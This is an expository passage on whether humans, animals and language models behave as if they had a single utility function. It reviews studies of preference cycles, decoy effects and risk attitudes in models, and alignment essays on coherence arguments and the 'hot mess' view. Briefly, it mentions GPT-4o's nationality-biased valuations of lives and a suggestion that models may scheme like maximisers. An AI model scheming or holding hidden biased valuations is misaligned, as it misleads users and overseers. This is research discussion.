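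Like the slime moulds, such an agent can violate regularity by choosing an old option more often when a new one appears. Suppose a famous cook is working tonight at restaurant B or restaurant C, with equal probability. A diner values restaurant A at 5 wherever the cook is, and B at 6 if the cook is there and 0 if not. Phoning to find out reduces her value by 1. If she can choose only between A and B, phoning gives her an average of ½ × 6 + ½ × 5 − 1 = 4.5, so she doesn't phone and goes to A. Now suppose she can also choose C, which she values at 12 if the cook is there and 0 if not. Phoning then gives her an average of ½ × 6 + ½ × 12 − 1 = 8, more than she can expect from any restaurant without phoning. She therefore phones, and half the time she goes to B, which she never chose when C wasn't an option.

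In this example, getting information reduces utility by a fixed amount, but Matějka and McKay prove that the same effect can occur with their cost function. A decoy effect can therefore rule out random utility without ruling out a single utility function. Researchers could test whether attention explains the effect by giving the agent the information without the loss of utility. If attention is the explanation, the effect should disappear.

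### Noisy choices and conflicting rules

In Ortega and Braun's model, an agent chooses inconsistently from one choice to the next even though its utility function stays the same. The table shows the results for pairwise comparisons of three options with utilities of 2, 1 and 0, where both options in each pair have the same default probability.

| β | Picks the better of two neighbouring options | Reverses itself if it faces that pair twice | Makes circular choices over the three pairs |
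|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 1 | 73% | 39% | 13% |
| 3 | 95% | 9% | 0.4% |

An observer with enough data could recover the agent's utilities and use them to predict how often it would make each choice. Although the agent violates the axioms, its utility function can still be compact, predictive and connected to what it does.

Another way to save computation is to store ready-made rules for different situations. Consider a man who always drives 20 minutes further to save £2 on petrol, but always pays £2 more at a supermarket where he saves 5 minutes of queueing. At the petrol station, he acts as if an hour of his time were worth at most £6, and at the supermarket as if it were worth at least £24. If money and free time are all he cares about, no single utility function fits both habits. Noise doesn't explain the inconsistency, because he makes the same choice every time in each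 situation.

Both rules may still be sensible, because following them takes almost no computation. A bounded-optimal program could consist entirely of such rules. The designer's utility function would then explain why the program contains them but not predict its choices when they conflict.

We can tell the two kinds of agent apart by giving them more time. The noisy agent's choices should move towards a single ranking. The man will keep making the same contradictory choices unless he uses the time to compare his rules.

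### Who decides how long to think?

If thinking uses resources, an agent should apparently think about how much to think. But making that decision also uses resources, so the agent should think about how much to think about it, and so on. In Ortega and colleagues' formal version of the problem, the agent maximises U − C instead of U, where C is the cost of deliberation, and this new problem is typically harder than the original.

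In their solution, the agent never considers how much time or energy its computation takes. It tries to maximise U until one of them runs out, then acts on the best answer it has. An outside observer can then describe it as trading utility against time and energy. In Lieder and Griffiths's account, evolution, development and learning solve the problem instead, by equipping people with heuristics that they don't have to work out on the spot. In bounded optimality, the designer solves it in advance.

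These answers stop the regress for the agent, but a designer, evolution or learning still has to find the program. Evolution and learning have limited time and information too, and Lieder and Griffiths accept that people's heuristics will therefore fall short of the best ones. A well-adapted agent's inconsistencies may thus include plain mistakes as well as sensible shortcuts that save computation.

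### Can the costs explain anything?

If researchers can choose the costs freely, they may be able to make any behaviour look optimal. Ortega and colleagues themselves point out that every policy is optimal for some objective, and Shah's twitching robot illustrates this difficulty. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for given initial beliefs, a suitable measure of information cost can make an inattentive agent's choice probabilities match those of any random utility model with additive noise. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that the agent really faces that cost.

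In *Resource-rational analysis vs. resource-rational humans*, Rahnev (2020) criticizes Lieder and Griffiths for sometimes shifting from offering a method to claiming that people are resource-rational. Replying to this and other commentaries, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) describe their approach as an advance in method.

The method can produce evidence that behavior is not optimal. In experiments that Lieder and Griffiths discuss, people judged which way most of the dots on a screen were moving and tried to earn as many points per second as they could. Researchers calculated when people should stop looking and answer, and found that they waited too long, which is evidence against the hypothesis that they were using their time optimally. Someone could defend the hypothesis by adding a special penalty for errors to the model, and researchers using the method are supposed to revise their assumptions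 when predictions fail. But the new assumption then needs its own test, as hunger did in the starling experiments.

### What cheaper computation should change

If computation takes fewer resources, random reversals should become rarer, as they do when β rises from 1 to 3 in the table. Raising the stakes should have the same effect, because tripling every difference in utility changes choices exactly as tripling β does. Inconsistencies from stopping a search early or not looking things up should also shrink, and an agent's default should matter less.

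Bracketing should decrease much more slowly. An agent with just enough computing power to check every combination of 30 yes-or-no decisions needs twice as much to include one more, and about a thousand times as much to include ten more. A better algorithm may help in particular cases, but if Camara's result applies, a capable agent will often do best with an approximation that violates the axioms.

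Extra computation will remove conflicts between an agent's stored rules only if the agent uses it to compare those rules. The agent might instead learn more rules for more situations, which would give it more chances to contradict itself.

Other departures from the axioms may not depend on computation. Ortega and Braun admit that their model doesn't straightforwardly explain the Allais choices. It might if β changed with the context or the agent had some further bias, but more computing power need not remove that variation or bias. The graduate with two job offers could think for a year and still have no preference between them, because a preferential gap need not come from a lack of thought.

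β also does not affect what the agent values. More computation would help the traveller in the desert see more reliably that a fifth litre of water is useless to her, but it would not make her want it.

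## Do language models have a single utility function?

Language models are in some ways easier to test than animals. They don't get full during an experiment, they can start each question with no memory of the last one, and researchers can describe the options in words. This makes it practical to collect thousands of choices and check whether one utility function fits them. But nearly all of these choices are hypothetical, so a careless answer has no consequences for the model, whereas a jay that picks the wrong tube gets fewer raisins.

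### Fitting utilities to forced choices

For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed each of 23 models two descriptions at a time, asked which state it would prefer, and told it to answer with only A or B.

Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so the researchers asked about a selection, concentrating on the pairs likely to tell them most. They presented the options in both orders and recorded how often each outcome won. They then fitted a Thurstonian model, a random utility model in which the noise follows a bell curve. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is

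P(x, y) = Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))],

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose x and y have average utilities of 1 and 0, and each has a standard deviation of 0.5. The formula gives x a 92% chance of winning. If y's standard deviation were 2, the chance would be only 69%.

In these results from early 2025, the fitted utilities predicted held-out choices more accurately for larger models. Larger models also had fewer preference cycles. In a randomly selected group of three outcomes, the probability of a cycle was below 1% for the largest models, compared with 25% for an agent that tossed a coin for every choice.

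Larger models were also more decisive, which Mazeika and colleagues took as a sign of completeness. This is weak evidence, because a forced choice can hide a preferential gap unless researchers also test whether slightly improving one option makes the model consistently choose it. Averaging over the two orders in which the options are presented creates the opposite problem, since a model that always answers A looks indifferent between all options.

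The fitted function uses only 1,000 numbers to represent up to 124,750 choice rates. Because it assigns a separate value to each outcome, it can predict choices between new pairings of the outcomes it was fitted on, but not choices that involve any other outcome.

### From outcomes to lotteries

The VNM axioms concern lotteries, so a consistent ranking of outcomes is not enough for coherence. Mazeika and colleagues offered models lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. They estimated each lottery's utility from the model's choices, as they did for any other outcome, and compared it with the average utility of the prizes. The difference was smaller in more capable models, including when the models had to supply the probabilities themselves. In one such case, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was close to the average utility of the individual candidates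 winning.

The Thurstonian fit measures the difference in utility between two outcomes by how reliably the model chooses one over the other, while the von Neumann-Morgenstern method measures it by choices between gambles. An agent could satisfy every von Neumann-Morgenstern axiom and still fail this test because its two scales differ, so a close match is good evidence that the model's choices follow expected utility.

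Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether the utilities were related to other things the models do. Probes trained on a model's internal activity could predict its utilities, for larger models almost as well as the fit itself. As with the probes that recovered a map of the grid, this doesn't show that the model uses the information. The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a burning museum. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time, so the utilities had some influence outside forced choices but often failed to predict the answer.

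Some of the fitted preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, traded roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, although it might deny valuing nationalities differently if someone asked it directly. To calculate such exchange rates, the researchers fitted the curve

U(N) = a·ln(N) + b

to the utility of N units of a good. This curve has no ceiling, since every doubling of N adds the same amount, but the researchers chose its form, so it is not evidence of unbounded utility.

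GPT-4o's choices between $1,000 now and a larger sum later also followed a hyperbolic curve, which can make an agent reverse its plans. Suppose an agent divides the value of any sum by 1 + 0.1n if it arrives in n months. It values $1,500 in six months at about $938, so it takes $1,000 now. If both payments are delayed by two more years, it values the $1,500 at $375 and the $1,000 at about $294, so it plans to wait for the $1,500. Two years later, if it still measures delays from the present, it will take the $1,000 instead. A single function can therefore fit every choice an agent makes today and still predict that the agent will reverse its plans later.

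### Does reasoning make choices more consistent?

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested all four VNM axioms, comparing models that answer immediately with models that first write out their reasoning, which developers call thinking. Models that answered immediately often failed even basic requirements. Thinking raised the proportion of decisions that satisfied the axioms, across model families and sizes.

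Extra computation should have this effect on a noisy agent, but there is another possible explanation. A model that thinks before choosing between a certain $5 and a 10% chance of $100 can work out that the gamble is worth $10 on average and take it. Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, the small model that Tak and colleagues studied most closely, did almost exactly this. It switched to the gamble as soon as the average winnings exceeded the sure amount, and it barely distorted the probabilities. It may value each dollar equally, or it may treat the question as an arithmetic problem with a right answer. If it is doing arithmetic, we have no reason to expect the same consistency in choices that arithmetic can't settle, such as one between a parrot and a change in property law.

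Qwen3-4B's choices were less orderly when the probabilities were unknown. It strongly preferred a known 50% chance of winning to a draw from an unknown mix of winning and losing tickets. This doesn't conflict with the VNM axioms, which take probabilities as given. But if an agent avoids the unknown mix whichever kind of ticket wins, no single set of probabilities fits its choices, and they violate Savage's axioms.

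The researchers could also change Qwen3-4B's preferences with a few words in the prompt. When told to feel fear, it almost never gambled, and when told to feel anger, it sometimes gambled at unfavourable odds. Its compliance with the axioms fell only modestly. We can treat the emotion as a state, as we did with hunger, because the researchers controlled it independently of the choices. But the resulting utility function then describes the model under one particular prompt, and another prompt can replace it.

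### Consistent about content, sensitive to presentation

A language model produces text in small units called tokens. Before producing each one, it scores every token in its vocabulary, then draws one with probabilities given by the Boltzmann rule. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that this makes the model's last step a random utility model by construction. The scores serve as utilities, and researchers can read them directly in open-weight models, whose internal numbers are public.

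However, the model assigns the scores to the letters A and B in a particular prompt, not to the options those letters stand for. It has a utility function over the options only if they keep their values when the prompt changes.

Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios, each with a stated average return and standard deviation. None of the models could reason before answering. On the content of the options they did very well:

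- Every model favoured a portfolio with a higher return and less risk over one that was worse in both respects.
- Among the groups of three portfolios that could reveal a cycle, the models ranked 86–100% consistently. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored lowest, and four models had perfect scores.
- As the researchers gradually improved a portfolio from worse than a rival to better, every model's preference crossed over somewhere in between. This is an easy test, as it was for the monkeys and their juice.

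The models did badly when only the presentation changed. When both options were the same portfolio, an unbiased model would have given each letter a probability of 50%, but nine of the twelve models gave one letter more than 95% on average. Buchanan and Foster note that this bias is harmless when the portfolios are identical. For most of their other tests, they swapped the two options and averaged the results, which removes a constant preference for one position.

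Adding a decoy, a third portfolio worse than both of the others, also changed how strongly models preferred one of the original two. For Google's Gemma 4 (31B), the average score corresponds to a change in the odds by a factor of about 15, enough to turn odds of 2 to 1 into 30 to 1. For Meta's Llama 3.1 (8B), the factor was only about 1.2, but this understates the decoy's relative effect because Llama's choices respond weakly to everything. An extra percentage point of return raises the logarithm of Gemma's odds by about 1.5 and Llama's by only 0.04. The decoy therefore had the same effect as roughly 2 extra percentage points of return for Gemma and 4 for Llama.

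These changes altered the strength of preferences but usually not their order. Like the shift in starlings, this change in strength is inconsistent with the Boltzmann rule applied to fixed values. Buchanan and Foster did not test the VNM independence axiom.

The high scores in Buchanan and Foster's tests do not necessarily contradict Tak and colleagues' finding that models fail basic requirements when they answer without thinking, because the two groups tested different things. Buchanan and Foster gave every option as two numbers and compared average preferences after cancelling out the effect of position, which removes much of the inconsistency a user would see in single answers. Some of Tak and colleagues' questions left the goal open to interpretation.

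Buchanan and Foster also estimated each model's attitude to risk by assuming that the value of a portfolio is

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the average return in per cent, σ is the standard deviation, and β here measures dislike of risk. All twelve models were risk-averse, with β between about 0.003 and 0.011. Consider a portfolio that returns 8% with a standard deviation of 20, and another that returns 14% with a standard deviation of 35. The least cautious model values them at about 6.6 and 9.6 and takes the riskier one. The most cautious values them at about 2.7 and −2.2 and takes the safer one.

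This formula is the expected value of x − βx², where x is the return. Taken literally, it means that a higher return is better only up to 1/(2β), or about 44% for the most cautious model, and worse beyond that. The researchers chose the quadratic as an approximation and asked only about average returns of up to 18%, so the formula is not good evidence that the model would turn down a guaranteed 60%.

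### Checking every implication at once

Tests of individual axioms can miss contradictions that appear only when many answers are considered together. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes using representation theorems, which state exactly when some objective fits an agent's behaviour. The VNM theorem is one, but it concerns preferences over every possible lottery. Other theorems apply to a finite list of answers. No other test of the same answers can improve on the test they provide, because if a model passes, some objective of the required kind fits all its answers.

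One such test concerns beliefs. Suppose a model assigns a 60% chance to rain tomorrow and a 50% chance to no rain. Someone who sells it two bets at those prices, one paying 50 cents if it rains and the other paying 50 cents if it doesn't, collects 55 cents and pays out 50 cents whatever the weather. The guaranteed profit, here 5 cents on total stakes of $1, measures how incoherent the two estimates are, and it is zero only if some set of probabilities fits them both. A second test applies GARP to choices from budgets, and a third checks whether one set of probabilities and one utility function together explain how a model divides money between uncertain events.

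Each test yields a number that developers could use in training as a penalty for inconsistency, without people having to mark the answers. Andrews ran no experiments but cites existing work on the separate tests. In 2023, Chen and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 budgets like those economists give people, and it scored above 0.997 on Afriat's index, compared with 0.88 for the Dutch adults in a different experiment. Andrews cautions that these tests involved only two goods and relatively few budgets. He also reports that later stress tests revealed substantial incoherence in the kind of preferences Mazeika and colleagues studied, so he regards the strength of their finding as contested.

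The proposal requires deciding which answers should agree. Andrews suggests assigning the model one role, such as a weather forecaster, for each batch of questions, because answers given in different roles need not agree. If the model changes its answer when a question is only reworded, he counts that as a violation. A model could pass in every role and still have no single utility function across them.

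### One ranking or several?

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether noise around a single ranking explains models' inconsistencies. They gave seven open-weight models every pair from four lists of 50 items. Two lists required value judgements (which joke is funnier, and which person a runaway car should hit), and the other two had correct answers (which American city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life). The researchers repeated each comparison with four wordings and both item orders.

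If a model's choices come from a single ranking and the same kind of noise affects every option, they must satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. Chawla and colleagues measured how far each model's choice rates departed from this condition and simulated how far a single noisy ranking would depart from it by chance. They rejected the single ranking in nearly all cases. The violations remained when they analyzed only answers to questions with the same wording and order.

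The result rules out only random utility models with the same noise on every option, though they describe it as ruling out all random utility models. The fit in *Utility Engineering* lets the noise differ between outcomes, and such a model can violate the condition while having a single ranking, like the agent that could barely judge C. But unequal noise can't explain everything they found. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B usually chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. With independent bell-curve noise, the option with the higher average utility is chosen more than half the time, however noisy it is, so the majority choices can't form a cycle.

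Chawla and colleagues propose that a model switches between several rankings, each of them transitive. The probability of choosing i over j is then

P(i, j) = Σ πₖ[αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ)Bₖ(i, j)].

Here πₖ is the probability of using ranking k, αₖ is the probability of choosing at random when using that ranking, and Bₖ is the Boltzmann probability for it. The effective number of rankings summarises the result. It is 2 if a model uses two rankings equally often and about 1.4 if it uses one of the two 90% of the time.

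| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64 (unreliable fit) | 2.99 | 4.08 |

On moral dilemmas, the effective number of rankings per model ranged from 1.00 to 4.89. The method allowed at most five rankings and reliably recovered up to four in simulations, so 4.89 indicates only that the model used many. Gemma 4's single ranking prioritized children and pregnant women. It resembled the most common human ranking, which accounted for 59% of answers in a large dataset. A second human ranking, which accounted for 26%, prioritized doctors and executives.

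The number of rankings depends on the subject as well as the model. Gemma 4 used one ranking for moral dilemmas and about three for jokes, so its consistency does not extend to every subject.

Some of the disagreement among a model's rankings in moral dilemmas may be confusion, although Chawla and colleagues interpret those rankings as competing systems of value. Their method also finds several rankings of city populations, which are matters of fact. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver, the 19th largest US city, third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one, which looks like confusion about Denver. The researchers acknowledge that correlated noise could produce similar patterns, and that nobody has checked their rankings against the models' written reasoning or internal activity.

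When the researchers hid a fifth of the pairs at a time, the mixture predicted the hidden choices at least as well as a single ranking in most cases. The gains were largest for moral dilemmas and half-lives. This is a good reason to prefer the mixture to a single Boltzmann model, though the researchers did not compare it with a single ranking whose noise varies between items.

A single utility function predicted choices so well in *Utility Engineering* partly because of how Mazeika and colleagues scored the predictions. They counted a prediction as correct if it named the outcome that the model chose more often. Suppose a model uses one ranking 80% of the time and the exact reverse the other 20%. In every pair, it would more often choose the outcome that the first ranking favors, so a single utility function would score 100%, although one answer in five comes from the opposite ranking. Regenwetter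 and his colleagues found the same ambiguity in people's choices.

### Judging on someone else's behalf

Some software uses a language model to estimate how much a user would pay for various products, based on the user's description of what they want. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tests whether one utility function can fit such estimates.

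The researchers used two methods to get the model's estimates of a user's preferences. Suppose flight A costs $300 and flight B costs $350. In the first method, they ask about each flight separately, and the model estimates that the user would pay at most $400 for A and $500 for B. The user would then gain $100 from A and $150 from B, so B's price could rise by $50 before the user became indifferent between them. In the second method, they ask directly how much B's price would have to change to make the user indifferent, and the model might estimate that it would have to fall by $20. The two results differ by $70, and the first method recommends B while the second recommends A.

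Ford and colleagues asked six models 300 such questions about flights, apartments and hotels, 15 times each, then looked for the dollar values that best fit each model's average answers. Each item could have any value, and they assumed only that an offer is worth the item's value minus its price. No set of values fit all the answers from any one model. The typical error was 1.6–6.1% of the price for flights and apartments and 19–45% for hotels, although the researchers warn that the hotel questions had a different structure.

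These errors remain in the averages, so asking the same question more often would not remove them. Depending on the model, the two methods gave significantly different estimates in 42–88% of comparisons. They clearly favoured opposite options in 2–12.5% of comparisons, ranging from 1 of 48 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to 6 of 48 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

The assumption about money may not hold for a renter with a fixed budget. She may be unable to pay $3,000 a month for any flat, however good, so her answers could fail the test even if her preferences were consistent. What people say they would pay also depends on how they are asked. Ford and colleagues collected no human answers, so they can't tell whether the models are less consistent than the users they stand in for.

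### Would a model work for what it prefers?

A utility function should help us predict what an agent does to get what it wants. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, using the same method as *Utility Engineering*. The outcomes were policies and numbers of lives saved among people of different religions or nationalities and animals of different species. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and kind of outcome.

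They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. They told the model that the task was a competition and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three language models judged each pair of texts without being told which outcome went with which text.

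The texts written for preferred outcomes won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), so the judges showed no clear preference for them over the others. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage when analyzed separately.

The models could have done better work, and the judges could recognise it. When Zhou and Ackerman added a plain instruction to make a strong effort, the texts won 76.8% of the time, with a reliable improvement in 25 of the 28 combinations. When they told a model that it was "world-class" instead of "skilled", its texts won 61.2% of the time.

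One objection is that the models may not have believed in the sponsor, or may not have connected the prize with the quality of their work. A weaker objection is that they had reason to do their best for every good outcome if effort had no downside, and even the low-ranked outcomes were often good, since they included saving lives. But models already doing their best would not have improved with the plain instruction. Preferred outcomes also gave no advantage over offering no outcome.

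The models did respond to the prize when the sponsor was going to fund something harmful. Their texts then won only 40.5% of the time against texts written with no sponsor. The researchers chose harmful outcomes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, rather than outcomes from each model's own ranking. Training against harm may therefore affect how well a model works, even though its ranking of ordinary outcomes doesn't.

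These utility functions do well on compactness and prediction but poorly on connection. However, the evidence concerns the quality of writing in response to a single prompt, and a model that acts over many steps might pursue a preferred outcome in other ways. Researchers could test connection more directly by changing a model's preferences. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 (8B) to have a chosen attitude to risk, and its choices between portfolios then closely matched the target. Researchers could similarly train a model to prefer one outcome, then offer that outcome as a prize to see whether the trained preference affects anything beyond stated choices.

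### Putting the results together

The results conflict less than their titles suggest, because the groups asked for different things.

| Test | What the models provided | Whose preferences | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | Choices between outcomes | The model's | 23 models available by early 2025, including GPT-4o |
| Tak and colleagues | Choices testing the axioms | The model's | Several families, with detailed results for Qwen3-4B |
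| Buchanan and Foster | One-letter choices between portfolios | The model's | 12 non-thinking models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet |
| Chawla and colleagues | Repeated choices between items | The model's | Seven open-weight models with 7–35 billion parameters |
| Ford and colleagues | Amounts in dollars | A user's | Six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 |
| Zhou and Ackerman | Choices, then written work | The model's | Seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2 |

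An ordinal ranking is enough to predict which of two outcomes a model will usually pick, but predicting how often it will pick that outcome, or how many dollars separate the two, requires cardinal values. The cardinal values change when researchers add a decoy or ask the question another way. A model can therefore rank most pairs consistently without having a stable strength of preference. This instability matters for VNM-coherence because a choice between lotteries depends on the sizes of the differences in utility.

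The dollar estimates are also the weakest evidence about a model's own preferences, because a person with consistent tastes could still give contradictory guesses about what a stranger would pay for a hotel. The estimates are better evidence about whether software should rely on a model to represent its user.

A single utility function often summarizes a model's stated choices well when the prompt, role and kind of question stay the same. None of these experiments found a function that holds across different prompts, roles and kinds of question and also predicts how hard the model will work. On this evidence, a language model's utility function applies only within a limited range, like a monkey's utility for juice.

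The models are also less capable than the strongest available in October 2026. GPT-4o dates from 2024, most of the open-weight models are small enough to run on a single powerful computer, and the newest systems in the table, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, have more capable successors. Results improved with size and with reasoning, which suggests that those successors would make fewer cycles in forced choices. There is less reason to expect them to give consistent dollar values, since Claude Opus 4.8 failed that test in all nine combinations of product and user description.

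## Do AI systems become more coherent as they become more capable?

Larger language models make fewer circular choices than smaller ones, but nearly all the evidence for this comes from hypothetical questions. The coherence argument is about machines that act in the world and are more capable than today's. To judge its prediction, we need to know what would make such machines coherent and how coherent they would become.

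### A force towards coherence

Katja Grace of AI Impacts accepts Rohin Shah's point that any behaviour fits some utility function (*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, 2021). She argues that coherence still matters, because an agent's behaviour can fit some utility function yet conflict with the preferences that produce it.

She describes an assistant program that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that includes morning classes, then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 and can't go to the classes. An observer could say the program simply likes this sequence of purchases. But if it actually wants its owner to have a good membership and plenty of money, and weighs the two differently from one offer to the next, it is wasting money by its own standards, which gives it a reason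 to change.

An agent that notices such losses might correct itself. Its developers might correct it or select agents without the problem, and coherent agents might outcompete incoherent ones. Grace analyzes only self-correction and expects the other routes to be similar.

Grace also expects these corrections to make agents more goal-directed. If an agent is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price from ten to fifteen blue balls, it will probably settle on a price of about twelve, which wastes fewer balls. It is much less likely to come to prefer one elaborate sequence of trades, which is the kind of preference Shah's twitching robot would need. She compares an incoherent agent to a company that rotates three chief executives, each of whom undoes some of the others' work.

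Training for long tasks should select for this kind of consistency. Suppose an agent has to write a program in 100 steps that all follow one design, and at each step it has a 1% chance of losing track of the design and ruining the program. It will succeed 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the time. If training reduces that chance to 0.1%, it will succeed about 90% of the time. Developers who reward finished programs will therefore favour agents that stick to one design, whether or not the developers know about the VNM axioms.

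*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) argues that developers increasingly train for coherence directly. It predicts that pressure for coherence will grow when many agents work together, because each has to be predictable enough for the others to plan around. It also cites Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), who found substantial incoherence even in capable models, though reasoning reduced it.

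### How strong is the force, and where does it lead?

Grace says we don't know how strong the force toward coherence is. After hundreds of thousands of years, people still make the inconsistent choices Allais described. She adds that this is a poor guide to machines, since computers have quickly learned to do things that took humans far longer. The strength of the force should depend on how much the agent loses through an inconsistency and how hard the inconsistency is to remove. Other forces may even favour apparent inconsistency, since hypocrisy can benefit a social animal.

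Even if an agent's choices don't frustrate any preferences of its own, its owner's preferences may create a similar pressure toward coherence. Suppose you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball, and your AI system buys one for $15 because it values red balls more on Tuesdays. The system may be perfectly consistent, but together you have wasted money, so you have a reason to change it.

Even a strong force towards coherence wouldn't determine which goals an agent ends up with. The car buyer with circular preferences could break the cycle by reversing any one of his three preferences, and each reversal would put a different car at the top of his ranking. An agent can also stop its losses without satisfying all the axioms. The graduate with two job offers can follow Thornley's policy of never taking an option she likes less than one she has turned down and still have no preference between law and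 music.

### Does a capable agent need one fixed goal?

In *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals?*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist questions the common assumption that an artificial general intelligence would have an outermost loop that serves one permanent goal and decides when to use each of the system's abilities. A capable system must pursue smaller goals well, such as fixing a bug or winning a game, but nostalgebraist sees no reason why all of them must serve one fixed goal. People pursue many goals effectively and sometimes change their minds about what matters most.

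Some writers on the online forum LessWrong go further and call strong coherence "anti-natural". By strong coherence they mean choosing whatever maximises the expected value of a single fixed utility function over states of the world. They argue that nobody knows how to design a sophisticated intelligent system directly, so developers have to find one through a search process such as training. This search strengthens whatever worked before in similar situations, so it produces values that are strong in some situations and weak in others. An agent with such values would not replace them with one fixed goal, because it would lose most of what it cares about, just as many people would refuse a pill that turned them into expected-utility maximisers.

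The pill example is a better argument against simple goals than against VNM-coherence. A woman who is gentle with her children and ruthless at chess can satisfy every axiom if the outcomes include her situation. A pill that kept all her values and only made her trade-offs between them consistent might be attractive. Also, an agent that refuses to change itself could still build a separate system with a fixed goal.

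In *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options*, Anna Salamon suggests that expected-utility maximisation may be one of several stable patterns for a mind. A mind may get better at whichever pattern it believes in or models itself on, whether that is maximising or something else. She also raises the possibility that language models sometimes scheme like maximisers because they are imitating people's predictions about AI.

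Her tentative example of another pattern is an economy, which can gain power over time without a fixed utility function. She credits the researcher Scott Garrabrant with the idea that an economy violates the independence axiom. Suppose a town will build either a library or a stadium, whichever attracts more money. Farmers have £60,000 to spend on a library, and merchants have £50,000 to spend on a stadium, so the town builds the library. Now suppose a flood might prevent the town from building either one. The farmers spend £20,000 on flood insurance, leaving £40,000 for the library. If the flood doesn't come, the town builds the stadium. The possible flood is common to both options, so by the independence axiom it shouldn't affect the choice between them.

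Salamon doesn't know of a mathematical account of how an economy would protect itself from thieves and invading armies. A VNM-coherent agent would also have to protect itself, by keeping new goals from taking over parts of its processor, and she doesn't know of a mathematical account of that either.

In a comment on the essay, Steven Byrnes objects that, all else equal, an agent that cares only about the distant future will affect it more than an agent that also cares about other things. This seems right, but such an agent might do best by creating minds unlike itself. For example, an agent that wants only to map one branch of mathematics might create researchers who enjoy mathematics in general, because it could leave them to work unsupervised. The world could then contain many minds with other motives even if a single-minded agent had won.

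### A survey about ants, people and companies

The machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) suspected that more intelligent things are less coherent, or more of a "hot mess". He recruited 14 people with backgrounds in neuroscience or machine learning. Some of them compiled a list of 60 AI models, animals and other organisms, well-known people, and organisations. Five people then ranked the entries by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, without knowing his hypothesis.

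One group of people judged the intelligence of living creatures, organisations and AI models, and another group judged their coherence. Within each category, the entries judged more intelligent were generally judged less coherent. AI models were also judged much less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence.

The group that ranked intelligence gave similar rankings, but the group that ranked coherence varied widely, probably because the coherence question was ambiguous. It asked how well a single fixed utility function could explain an entity's behaviour, how consistent the entity's goals were, and how far it was from being a hot mess of self-undermining behaviour. An ant that only gathers food may do well on the first part because its goals are easy to describe. A person's goals are more complicated, but they may still be consistent.

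Sohl-Dickstein calls the survey a pilot experiment and raises a similar worry, that crows may be as coherent as sea anemones but seem less so because we understand fewer of their actions. He also accepts that an entity could become less coherent and more effective at the same time. On his rough rule, an entity's effectiveness is its total capability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. If capability rises from 10 to 100 while the share falls from 90% to 30%, effectiveness rises from 9 to 30. In *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Jakub therefore prefers to ask how much influence a system exerts on its environment.

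### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Sohl-Dickstein later helped to test the idea by measuring AI systems directly. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail in the same way each time or in different ways. They gave a model the same task repeatedly and split its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one. Variance measures how widely its individual answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, added up over all the questions:

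error-incoherence = total variance / total error.

Suppose a question has four options and the right answer is A. We can write each answer as four numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the rest, and define the error as the squared distance from (1, 0, 0, 0). An answer of B has an error of 1² + 1² = 2. If a model answers A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, its average answer is (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0), so its squared bias is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.

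| Model's answers | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A 50%, B 50% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A 90%, B 10% | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

The most accurate model has the highest error-incoherence, even though it gives the same wrong answer every time it errs. The measure describes the composition of a model's errors, not how often they occur. Hägele and colleagues mainly used a version based on the logarithms of probabilities, but found similar patterns with this one.

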